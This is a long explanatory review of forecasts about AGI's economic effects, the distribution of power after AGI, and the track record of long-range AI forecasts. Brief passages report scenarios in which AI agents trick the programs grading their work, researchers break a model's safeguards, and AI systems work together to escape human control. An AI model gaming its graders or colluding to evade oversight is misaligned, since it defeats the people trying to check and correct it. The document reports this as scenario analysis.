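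The result partly follows from how little these economists expected rapid progress to raise growth. A quarter of them put the chance of rapid progress at 6.7% or less, and another quarter put it at 20% or more. If rapid progress adds only about a percentage point to growth, that gap changes expected growth by little more than 0.1 points. If rapid progress brought 30% growth, the same gap would change expected growth by nearly four points. The finding is good evidence about economists who expect modest effects, but it doesn't settle the dispute with people who expect explosive ones.

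The method also hides some of the disagreement about the pace of progress. Karger and colleagues combined slow and moderate progress into one category for this calculation, so economists who disagreed about which was likelier appeared to disagree about effects. This probably matters little, since median growth forecasts for the two differed by only 0.6 percentage points. They also capped growth at 10% to keep a few extreme forecasts from dominating the results, and discarded 11% to 21% of the economists' forecasts, depending on the question, because the answers were inconsistent.

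The survey has weaknesses too. Only about 3% of the experts Karger and colleagues contacted finished it. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the list of well-known names. Adjusting for experience and region made little difference. The survey also displayed historical data prominently, which may have pulled forecasts towards past trends. Each description of AI progress combined office work with robotics, so people who assumed rapid progress may have imagined different machines. A separate panel in February 2026 thought rapid progress was more likely than this group did, but made similar economic forecasts.

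### Wages after AGI

In *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future* (2023), the economist Anton Korinek, who studies AGI, defines it as AI that can do all human work and describes three scenarios. In the first, AI takes over many mental tasks and people move to new and more productive jobs, as they have before. In the second, AI gradually reaches AGI over 20 years, and in the third it does so within five. He gave each scenario more than a 10% chance. Whether the first scenario or one of the other two happens depends on whether people can always move to harder tasks, or whether there is a limit to what a human brain can do and AI is approaching it.

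Wages rise at first in all three scenarios. While some tasks still need people, machines make everything else cheaper and more plentiful, so human work becomes relatively scarce and employers pay more for it. In the two AGI scenarios, wages collapse once machines can do every task, and output grows much faster because a shortage of workers no longer limits it. Karger and colleagues report that in a later model of Korinek's, productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse, unless governments redistribute the gains.

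Korinek notes that regulation, slow-moving organisations or a shortage of chips could delay these economic changes. People may also want to keep some jobs for humans, such as priest, judge and lawmaker.

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work, which growth requires, and supplementary work, which it doesn't. He argues that in the long run, as computing power grows, machines take over all the bottleneck work. Some supplementary work may stay with people forever, because the computing power needed to replace them is more useful elsewhere. According to Fortune (2026), he thinks the work left to people could include most of today's jobs.

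Restrepo disagrees with Jones and Tonetti here. In their model every task is essential, so a single job that machines can't do limits the whole economy. Restrepo thinks some jobs could stay human without limiting anything else. For example, a shortage of string quartets needn't limit the number of power stations, but a shortage of human electricians would, until robots could do the wiring. Growth depends more on whether the last human jobs are like the musician's or the electrician's than on how many there are.

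In Restrepo's model, wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. If an AI can do a bookkeeper's job with $15,000 of computing a year, no employer has reason to pay a human bookkeeper more than that. If better software then cuts the computing needed to a tenth, the most a bookkeeper can earn falls to $1,500. Wages would stay higher in jobs that take a lot of computing to do.

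Labour's share of national income falls to zero in this model, but no one's pay has to fall. Suppose workers earn 60 out of every 100 units of output. If output rises a hundredfold and their total pay stays the same, they earn 60 out of 10,000, or 0.6%. They could buy as much as before, except for things in fixed supply, such as well-located land, because the owners of machines could outbid them.

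### Who owns the machines

If most income came from machines, a family's living standards would depend mainly on what it owned or what the government gave it. Ownership is already very unequal. In 2023, the average household in the richest tenth of Americans had about 22 times as much wealth as the average household in the other nine-tenths. If all income were distributed in proportion to wealth, the richest tenth would receive 71% of it.

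Korinek argues that society could compensate workers for falling wages out of the surge in output, because both would result from abundant machines replacing scarce labour. If output rose tenfold, a tenth of it would equal everything the economy produces today. Collecting that tenth would require a different tax system, because many existing ones tax wages while letting firms deduct the cost of the machines that replace workers.

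Countries that owned few of the machines would have a harder problem. Karger and colleagues cite work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz on how AI could concentrate profits in the richest countries and make it harder for poorer ones to catch up the way they did in the twentieth century. If a country's garment factories lost their orders to robots abroad, its government couldn't tax the robots' owners.

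### What the job market shows so far

The clearest sign of AI in employment figures is among young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. In their August 2026 update, the gap was 19%. Wages in these jobs rose, which could mean that firms were employing fewer, more experienced people.

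AI may not be the cause of the decline. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it wasn't closely linked to whether a firm had adopted AI. Weaker demand for what these firms sell might explain it. Karger and colleagues also cite a study by Gimbel and others, which found that the mix of occupations in the US had stayed broadly stable.

Even a clear answer would reveal little about a world with AGI, because these studies measure AI that still needs people to check its work and do the parts it can't. Experienced workers can become more valuable at this stage because AI makes the rest of the job cheaper. The weak-link model predicts that this will continue until machines can do the workers' part too. Wages also rise before they collapse in Korinek's scenarios. A government that looked only at pay would therefore see it rising in all three scenarios until AGI was close.

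## Who would hold power, and what people would do

Researchers have mostly used arguments and scenarios to study who would control AGI and whether voters could still remove a government that misused it. Figures for growth and wages don't cover these questions, and there is little direct evidence because no society has ever lived with AGI. Even the rivalry between the United States and China has had "comparatively less rigorous attention" than the technology, according to *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS.

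### RAND's eight worlds

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, written for RAND by Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), describes eight possible worlds. It defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, which is stricter than the economic definition, and assumes that AGI will transform the world. It sorts the eight worlds by whether one developer leads or several race closely, and by which countries gain power.

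| | The US gains | US rivals gain | Both lose power | Development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Several developers** | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| **One leading developer** | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In the New '90s scenario, the United States has no equal, as in the decade after the Cold War. American companies build AGI in close partnership with their government. AI is much better at finding security flaws than fixing them, so the government takes direct control of it instead of letting it spread. Other countries are more than a year behind in building AGI and years behind in using it, perhaps because they can't get enough chips or steal the American models. The United States pulls ahead in biology, materials and manufacturing, its military grows stronger,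 and it decides who else may use AGI.

In The Wild Frontier, AGI is cheap and easy to build. Export controls on chips fail, and powerful models spread because they are released by their developers or stolen. Companies, criminals and political radicals all run their own systems, some without safeguards. Governments face cyberattacks, sudden job losses and hostile states at the same time, and the United States and China both lose power to smaller groups.

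AI is dangerous in both worlds, but a government can contain it only in The New '90s. The difference depends largely on cost and pace. At the rate Epoch AI has measured, a one-year lead is roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. If the leader then automated its research and progressed ten times as fast as its rivals, its lead would grow by nine years' worth of progress within a year. But if computing costs kept falling fourfold a year, rivals could soon afford to copy whatever only the leader can afford today. A leader could keep its power only by staying so far ahead that older abilities hardly mattered, or by keeping chips from everyone else.

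A breakthrough that worked only with enormous amounts of computing power would help whoever had the most chips. But Pavel and colleagues point out that one that sharply cut the resources needed for AGI could quickly spread it to many developers.

Pavel and colleagues chose these worlds for their impact rather than their likelihood, and tested them in 26 interviews, mostly with AI experts. They also judge success by American power. The United States and China might both gain at everyone else's expense, which would matter a great deal to Brazil or Nigeria, but this outcome has no separate column. They put it in the columns where one of the two comes out ahead. Cold War 2, for example, counts as a gain for US rivals because China catches up with the United States.

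### Rival states

In Mushroom Cloud Computing, a war could start before anyone has AGI. China fears that the American lead will leave it permanently weaker, so it escalates, perhaps by threatening to take Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Pavel and colleagues compare this with Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, but note that China has nuclear weapons and close trading ties that might restrain it. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the greatest danger lies in this uncertain period before AGI or in the race itself.

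Beliefs about pace could affect what governments do, because the faster AI seems to be improving, the more a government would seem to lose by pausing to negotiate. In the 2024 war games that Sarma and colleagues describe, participants' advice varied with how much lead time they thought they had. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes newer RAND exercises in which participants face a crisis for US security or the US economy that is also a step towards AI that transforms the world. A simulated National Security Advisor helps them interpret the crisis.

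Shared danger could make a deal easier. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race with game theory and finds that risks such as misuse or AI with the wrong goals could create conditions for cooperation. A much simpler game, with invented numbers, shows why. Two countries each choose whether to race or hold back. In the version with a shared risk, each country that races adds a 10% chance of a disaster in which both countries lose 35 points.

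| A country's choice | Its score if the rival holds back | Its score if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back, no shared risk | 5 | 0 |
| Race, no shared risk | 8 | 4 |
| Hold back, shared risk | 5 | −3.5 |
| Race, shared risk | 4.5 | −3 |

A country does better by racing to build AGI, whatever its rival does, unless racing endangers them both. In that case it does better by holding back, but only if its rival holds back too. A treaty therefore needs inspections that both sides trust. In The Corked Bottle, an AI accident frightens governments into signing a treaty, but inspections are patchy, and the United States and China both secretly keep developing AGI. Inspection would be even harder if a breakthrough allowed AGI to be trained on a small, easily hidden set of chips.

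AGI might also favour dictatorships over democracies. In Authoritarian Advantage, AI surveillance identifies dissidents almost perfectly, while democracies struggle with disinformation and unemployment. Pavel and colleagues add that dictators get bad advice because their subordinates are afraid to contradict them, and that a loyal, truthful AI adviser could fix this. But loyalty and truthfulness may conflict. The engineers who built the adviser would have the same reasons as other subordinates to keep it from annoying the ruler. In The AGI Coup, Pavel and colleagues themselves imagine AI systems that pursue their own goals and work together to escape human control.

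### How control could spread or concentrate

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, also distinguishes between centralised and decentralised control. Its other variable is whether automated research rapidly increases AI's abilities or progress levels off. The five scenarios range from a new "AI winter", in which investment dries up, to an intelligence explosion, and each has two endings.

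Plateau combines gradual progress with many developers. AI companies run short of good data, and agents learn to trick the programs that grade their work. Progress has largely stalled by late 2026, which didn't happen in reality. In early 2027, a fictional company called FrontierAI gambles on a new training method and five times the computing power that any public model has used.

In one ending the gamble fails and AI shares crash, but cheap, open models remain and most people have time to adapt. In the other, the gamble succeeds. Rivals hire FrontierAI's researchers and learn its secrets. Within four months another company has a similar model, which it lets anyone download. By December a group of researchers has broken the model's safeguards. Criminals use uncensored copies to attack shops, delivery networks and local governments. The major powers ban the open release of large models, and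 small firms have to buy protection from companies that keep their models private.

In this ending, wide access to dangerous AI creates a demand for security that gives a few companies more power. FrontierAI's breakthrough gives it only a four-month lead. Another RAND report calls an early lead in AGI a "decisive economic advantage" if it becomes lasting and self-reinforcing. Four months might be enough to gain one if AI were already speeding up its own development, but probably not at today's pace.

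In Big AI, a few companies take control even though their AI still needs people to check its work. Rivals can't get enough computing power, a series of deepfake crises pushes the United States towards restricting open models, and investors demand closed ones. In one ending, AI agents drive growth but leave many workers behind. In the other, a handful of firms become too powerful for governments to challenge. Control could therefore become concentrated without a fast takeoff or another breakthrough, as long as chips stayed scarce.

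### Why governments need people

People could also lose power without any company, country or AI seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue this in six steps:

1. Economies and governments serve human interests fairly well today.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
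3. As AI takes over that work, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Markets and governments already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI would pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Losses in one area cause losses in others. For example, a company that grows richer can buy political influence and use it to grow richer still.
6. Eventually people can't regain control, and might even be unable to secure what they need to live.

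A government that relies on income tax loses money when its people are ill, badly educated or on strike. To crush a protest, it needs soldiers who will obey, and to enforce an unjust law, it needs officials and judges who will go along with it. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, drones did the policing and software decided court cases, a government would have much less to lose by ignoring its people.

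The closest thing to evidence comes from rentier states, which live mainly on income from oil or other resources. *Position* (2026), which proposes a "token tax" on AI, says that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have little reason to look after them. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which spend heavily on services and jobs for their citizens. But citizens of neither country can vote out their rulers, so the comparison gives more reason to expect that people would lose political power after AGI than that they would become poor.

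Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is, which suggests that strong institutions can survive this kind of income. But Norway's government still needs people to teach children and patrol streets, and a government with AGI might not.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes ordinary delegation from permanent disempowerment. Permanent disempowerment requires that people have lost meaningful influence over society's direction and have no realistic way to regain it. A parliament that lets AI draft its budget hasn't reached that point if its members can still understand the budget, reject it and write another.

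People could lose power to AI quickly or slowly. If progress is slow, each decision to hand work to AI may seem sensible, and officials may lose their skills over a generation without noticing. If progress is fast, institutions have no time to adapt. Breakthroughs matter more than pace, because people keep some power as long as AI can't replace them. If robots remained clumsy, for example, a strike by electricians could still shut down a data centre.

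### Votes, laws and property

People could use democracy to protect themselves. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper about who is liable for what AI agents do, says that humans will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. Governments could also redistribute the gains from AI, especially to people who lose their jobs.

But people might keep the vote while real power moves elsewhere. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes institutions that treat human judgement as a delay and bypass it. Each time they do, they become less able to exercise that judgement, until nobody has the expertise or standing to challenge the AI. A planning committee, for example, might still have the right to reject AI recommendations after its last member who could read a flood map has retired. There is direct evidence for part of this. Pavel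 and colleagues cite research on automation bias, in which human overseers defer to imperfect automated systems, especially when they have to decide quickly or can't easily check the result.

Laws could require human involvement. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that law will be a key way to protect human participation from competitive pressure to replace people, and that AI could make it cheaper for ordinary people to use the courts and influence legislation. How well such a law works probably depends on how much it disadvantages the country that passes it. A rule that only a human judge may send someone to prison would disadvantage a country fairly little, but a rule that a human must approve every military action might not last if a rival's drones could react in a fraction of a second.

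*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that democracies already fail to hold economic power to account, so it is "simply delusional" to expect them to do so with AI companies. That conclusion is too strong, since elected governments have broken up monopolies, taxed fortunes and created public pensions. But they did so when they needed their citizens as workers and soldiers, so their record doesn't show that votes alone would be enough to control AI companies.

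People who no longer had jobs might live off shares in AI companies, much as pensioners live off savings. But many people own almost nothing, and those with savings would have to pick the right investments while the economy changed. Their property would also be safe only while the government chose to protect it. Pensioners today have votes, and they have working relatives whom governments need.

A token tax could support people without property, but a government funded mainly by taxing AI would depend on AI companies, much as an oil state depends on its wells. It would have more reason to protect those companies than its citizens, unless the law guaranteed citizens a share that politicians couldn't easily take away.

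### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that in Kulveit and colleagues' account, each loss of influence leads to another and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička thinks people would notice what was happening, interpret it in different ways and organise, so the process might slow down, reverse or split into different paths. The mere expectation of AGI could also cause upheaval, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. He calls a sudden social break of this kind a "social singularity".

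This makes a smooth slide less likely, but resistance depends on people still having something to withhold. A strike by office workers puts pressure on their employer only while it needs them. Slow progress could give people decades to organise, but in a fast takeoff the first mass lay-offs might come only months before strikes stopped working.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also suggests that society could deal with problems as they emerged. Its author guesses that gradual disempowerment is a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. The post adds that handing decisions to AI that truly served human interests might be very good, because humans are often selfish and incompetent. This is a reasonable argument for delegating many decisions, but a weak one for giving up the ability to take them back, because people may discover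 only later that the AI didn't serve them well.

### What a 2025 workshop found missing

On 14 July 2025, researchers and policy experts met at the Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria workshop to discuss how societies might work after AGI. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* summarises the talks and Duvenaud's conclusions. Duvenaud co-organised the workshop and co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

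Two of the talks addressed whether governments would keep looking after their people. Morgan MacInnes presented work with Allan Dafoe arguing that technological competition can push states to reduce protections for their own citizens. Liam Patell replied with a model in which citizens' welfare can survive under certain conditions, such as competition between only two states. If Patell is right, a world dominated by the United States and China might be safer for ordinary people than one with many rivals, even though it would concentrate more power.

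Other speakers discussed what part people might play. Aviv Ovadya considered AI delegates that could represent citizens in large-scale decisions. Richard Ngo suggested that beings with very different levels of intelligence and power could relate to each other as parents and children do. If humans were the children, they might be well cared for but would have little say in big decisions.

Duvenaud concluded that there was "still basically no plan or positive vision" for the world after AGI. He thought nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible way for human interests to be respected. He had already argued in print that people could lose control, so others might judge the state of planning less harshly.

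He also wished he had asked the speakers for more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones. One might be that a government that comes to rely less on taxing wages will spend less on schools and health care within ten years, even in a democracy. Researchers could test this now on countries that discovered oil, and again as AI changes where governments get their money.

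## How reliable long-range forecasts have been

No forecast of AGI's date has come true yet, but many older forecasts about technology and world politics can now be checked, as can some recent ones about AI. Experts have sometimes made accurate forecasts 25 years ahead, mostly about things that change slowly. Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI's progress on tests, while predictions about its effects on jobs have tended to be too early.

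### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Suppose it rains on 40 days out of 100. Someone who says "40%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. A second forecaster says 70% on 50 of the days, and it rains on 35 of them. On the other 50 days they say 10%, and it rains on five. This forecaster is also calibrated, and their forecasts are more useful because they separate the days when rain is likely from the days when it isn't.

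The Brier score takes account of both skills. For each forecast it is

(f − x)²

where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In the example, the first forecaster averages 0.24 and the second 0.15. Confident mistakes are expensive. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

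### Forecasts made decades ahead

*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best evidence on long-range forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and other well-educated people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which borders would change. The last forecast period ended in 2022. The table gives Brier scores averaged over all three periods. Lower scores are better.

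| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in the subject | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Giving every case the true average risk | about 0.08 | about 0.13 |

Specialists in nuclear weapons clearly did better than non-specialists. When they thought a country was more likely than not to acquire nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage. As forecasts reached further ahead, errors about borders grew two and a half times as fast as errors about nuclear weapons.

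The study was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues chose rare events with known warning signs, which they call "easy questions in a placid period of history". AGI is a much harder question because nobody knows what the last steps before it look like, whereas a forecaster in 1988 could see that Pakistan had a weapons programme.

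In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of someone using a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years at 11%, while the other forecasters put it at 18%. No one used one, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if someone had. Forecasters can therefore have a good record on ordinary events and still be poor at anticipating an unprecedented one, such as the arrival of AGI.

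Superforecasters have mostly earned their reputation with forecasts over much shorter periods. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the tournament that made them famous ran from 2011 to 2015, and its questions were generally about events a month to a year away.

Long-range forecasts of technology have a poorer record. In *The Year 2000*, published in 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that a panel of eight experts judged about 45% of them to have happened, including satellite broadcasts directly to homes and the widespread use of computers in business. Those that had not happened included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

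Kahn and Wiener seem to have been far too confident. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), Muehlhauser concludes from their wording that they expected 90% to 95% of the list to come true. If they gave each item a 90% chance and 45 of the 100 happened, their Brier score was 0.45. Saying 50% every time would have earned them a better score of 0.25. But much of the list was vague, and nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same innovations were, so it is hard to say how much skill it took to get 45% right. Muehlhauser later looked for better examples, and reports in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that old long-range forecasts are often too imprecise to score.

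The list's forecasts about computers and communication were much more accurate, and Albright counts about 80% of them as correct. One likely reason is that chips were improving steadily, so forecasters could estimate when a known idea would become affordable. AI forecasters who extrapolate effective compute do something similar. This method should work better for predicting cheaper versions of today's AI than for predicting an ability that nobody knows how to build.

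### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to 1950. They reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. The dates often differed by fifty years. Just over a third put AI between 16 and 25 years after the prediction, which is soon enough to sound important, though the predictor may have retired by then. They also tested a popular joke that people expect AI just in time to save them from dying. The joke seems unfair, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

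Armstrong and Sotala's best-known result, that experts predicted the same dates as everyone else, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, but they thought it showed whether the predictor was an expert. Both accept the correction. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 54% of AGI researchers' predictions gave dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of other AI researchers' predictions. People who expect AGI soon are probably more likely to work on it.

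By 2012, fifteen of the predicted dates had passed without human-level AI. Predictions of later dates, such as 2100, couldn't have failed yet, so these failures show that some early optimists were wrong but not that the later dates are also too early. There were also early pessimists. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), when Donald Michie polled the audience of a London lecture series in 1972, most people expected human-level AI to take at least 50 years.

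### Surveys of researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The table gives the year by which the researchers thought there was a 50% chance that machines could do every task or work in every occupation. The first occupation date comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and the last row from Portfolio.

| Year of survey | Every task | Every occupation |
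|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task barely changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, after the release of ChatGPT. Their forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. When Grace and colleagues asked about the same 32 tasks in 2022 and 2023, the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average, and eleven moved later. Bigger changes in the forecasts for the hardest tasks could explain the 13-year shift, but it may also reflect a change of mood among researchers.

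The wording of the question affects forecasts about as much as eight years of progress. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the years by which machines would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of doing every task. They asked the other half for the chance of this happening within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34 years. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so the published date combines them.

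The choice of respondents matters too. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled experts in 2012 and 2013, using a different definition, and got a 50% chance of AGI by 2040 to 2050. Anyone who compared that with the 2016 survey might have thought AGI was getting further away. In the December 2024 survey, about 10% of invited researchers replied. Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because their employers now publish less research.

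### Expert panels and prediction platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. In spring 2026 the experts' median date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The panel defines AGI as AI that beats the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person, according to Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

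Lee compares this with the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, which in October 2026 predicted "AGI 2027". The review doesn't define AGI, so next year Benaich could argue for almost any verdict. But he grades his predictions every year, which few forecasters do. He marked two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

On Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter and update forecasts, the expected dates have moved in both directions. Sarma and colleagues report that the predicted wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about five. But the date for "weakly general AI", which stood at around 2026 for much of 2023 and 2024, had slipped to August 2028 by July 2026, even though AI had improved quickly. Some of the delay may come from the question's rules, which require a system to pass a particular kind of Turing test, in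 which it must convince judges that it is human. Somebody has to organise that test before any system can pass it. The stricter question on Metaculus, which stood at October 2032, also requires a robot to assemble a complicated model car.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various risks made forecasts for dates up to 2100. Some of the questions can now be answered. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI had achieved by the summer of 2025.

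| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9% | 21% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20% | 44% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2% | 9% |

Both groups were too pessimistic, and the superforecasters were much worse. Both groups expected green hydrogen to get cheaper faster than it did, so they weren't pessimistic about all technology. Superforecasters often start from how frequently something happened in the past, which works well for elections and wars but badly when the rate of change is rising.

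The same pattern continued over the 18 months to October 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, followed by AI experts. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it within six to 18 months. His own forecasts for the end of 2026 were too slow, even though he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. These results cover only a short period, and a group that always expects fast progress will look accurate whenever progress is fast.

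*AI 2027* overestimated how fast AI would progress in 2025. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for that year in February 2026, they found that most of the qualitative ones were on schedule but that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. For example, they had expected coding agents to score 85% on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, and the best scored about 75%. If progress ran at 65% of the predicted pace from publication onwards, the superhuman coder would arrive in about March 2028 instead of March 2027, and superintelligence in spring 2029 instead of December 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own predictions, but the predictions were specific enough for others to check the results. The grades cover only the early part of the scenario, so its predictions about a takeoff are still untested.

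Researchers have also been wrong about the order in which abilities would arrive. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers expected robots to be able to wire a new house in 17 years and AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in 27. A government that planned around these forecasts would have prepared electricians for automation before mathematicians. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis holds up, AI has solved such a problem within three years, with a mathematician's help, while robots are still far from being able to wire a house.

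### From test scores to jobs

People who forecast AI's abilities well can still be wrong about what those abilities will do to society. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher within a century, and that people would need to work only about 15 hours a week. Britain has reached the lower end of his range, but full-time workers there still work well over 30 hours a week.

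Predictions about AI and work have often failed too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five well-known forecasts that have come due. Only the forecast that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 came true. Three of the four failures were about work: that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The fourth was that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks forecasts that attracted attention, so its results don't show how often AI forecasts in general come true.

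The failures have different causes. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years. AI did become good at finding particular problems in scans, but radiologists also examine patients, advise other doctors and take legal responsibility. Many hospitals still can't hire enough of them. Amodei came closer when he said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Anthropic has since reported that figure for its own code, at least a year late, and most companies are further behind.

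Although the company leaders came closest in forecasting AI's abilities, they have been among the most over-optimistic about its effect on work. This fits the view that AI will spread slowly, but the evidence is thin. Karger and colleagues' survey covers both subjects, but its main forecasts can't be scored until 2030. A proper test would check whether the people who forecast abilities well also forecast effects on work well. The closest thing so far is the 2022 tournament, which found no clear link between people's accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of long-range risk. So far, then, a correct forecast about AI in a mathematics contest gives little reason to trust the same person's forecast of unemployment.

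### Problems that more data won't remove

Calibration takes many events to measure, and AGI will arrive at most once. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 10% chance and another gives it 60%. If it arrives by then, the second gets the better Brier score, 0.16 against 0.81. But events with a 10% chance sometimes happen, so this one result can't show whether either forecaster was well calibrated. It would also come too late to help anyone prepare. Forecasts of smaller steps, such as when AI can run a month-long project, can be checked sooner, though someone who predicts those steps well may still misjudge what remains before AGI.

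Adding more forecasters helps less than it seems to, because they share information. Tetlock and colleagues found that averaging many people's forecasts improved accuracy, especially at 25 years, but that each extra person added less. If each of N forecasters is typically wrong by s years, and their errors have a correlation of r, the average is typically wrong by

s × √(r + (1 − r)/N)

If 2,000 forecasters were each typically wrong by ten years and their errors were independent, their average forecast would typically be wrong by about three months. If the correlation between their errors were 0.5, the average would typically be wrong by about seven years, and asking another 2,000 people would make almost no difference.

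AI forecasters' errors are probably quite strongly correlated. Many read the same METR chart, and many know each other. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* notes that 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long taken AGI seriously. The tournament also scored some long-range answers by how well people predicted each other's views, which doesn't test whether those views are right. Sarma and colleagues argue that the move to earlier dates is more convincing because surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power all show it. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the people behind these methods didn't read one another's results.

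AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests that published dates are biased early because optimists are more likely to become AI experts and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. Company leaders also have a financial incentive to be optimistic, while a professor who has spent a career on a rival method has a reason to expect the current one to fail. AI Impacts still guesses that AI predictions are fairly informative. In the past few years, however, most experts' predictions have clearly been biased late.

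Forecasts can also change the future they describe. For decades, chip companies used Moore's law, the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years, as a timetable for their own research. Predictions of AGI may likewise speed its arrival by persuading investors to pay for data centres. Sarma and colleagues treat that investment as a sign of what well-informed people expect, but if investors are responding to published forecasts, their investment shouldn't count as separate evidence.

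A warning can help prevent what it predicts. If *AI 2027* helped persuade the United States and China to slow down, superintelligence would arrive later than in the scenario. It would be unfair to count that as a failed forecast, but counting it as a success would let any forecaster whose warning didn't come true claim to have prevented the outcome. Forecasters can reduce this problem by stating what policy they assume, but they can't remove it, because the forecast may influence the policy.

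### Reading a wide interval

In the 2023 survey, researchers gave machines a 10% chance of being able to do every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% estimate means that a date before 2047 is as likely as a later one. A newspaper might shorten this to "AGI by 2047", which would leave out the uncertainty and wrongly suggest that 2047 itself is special.

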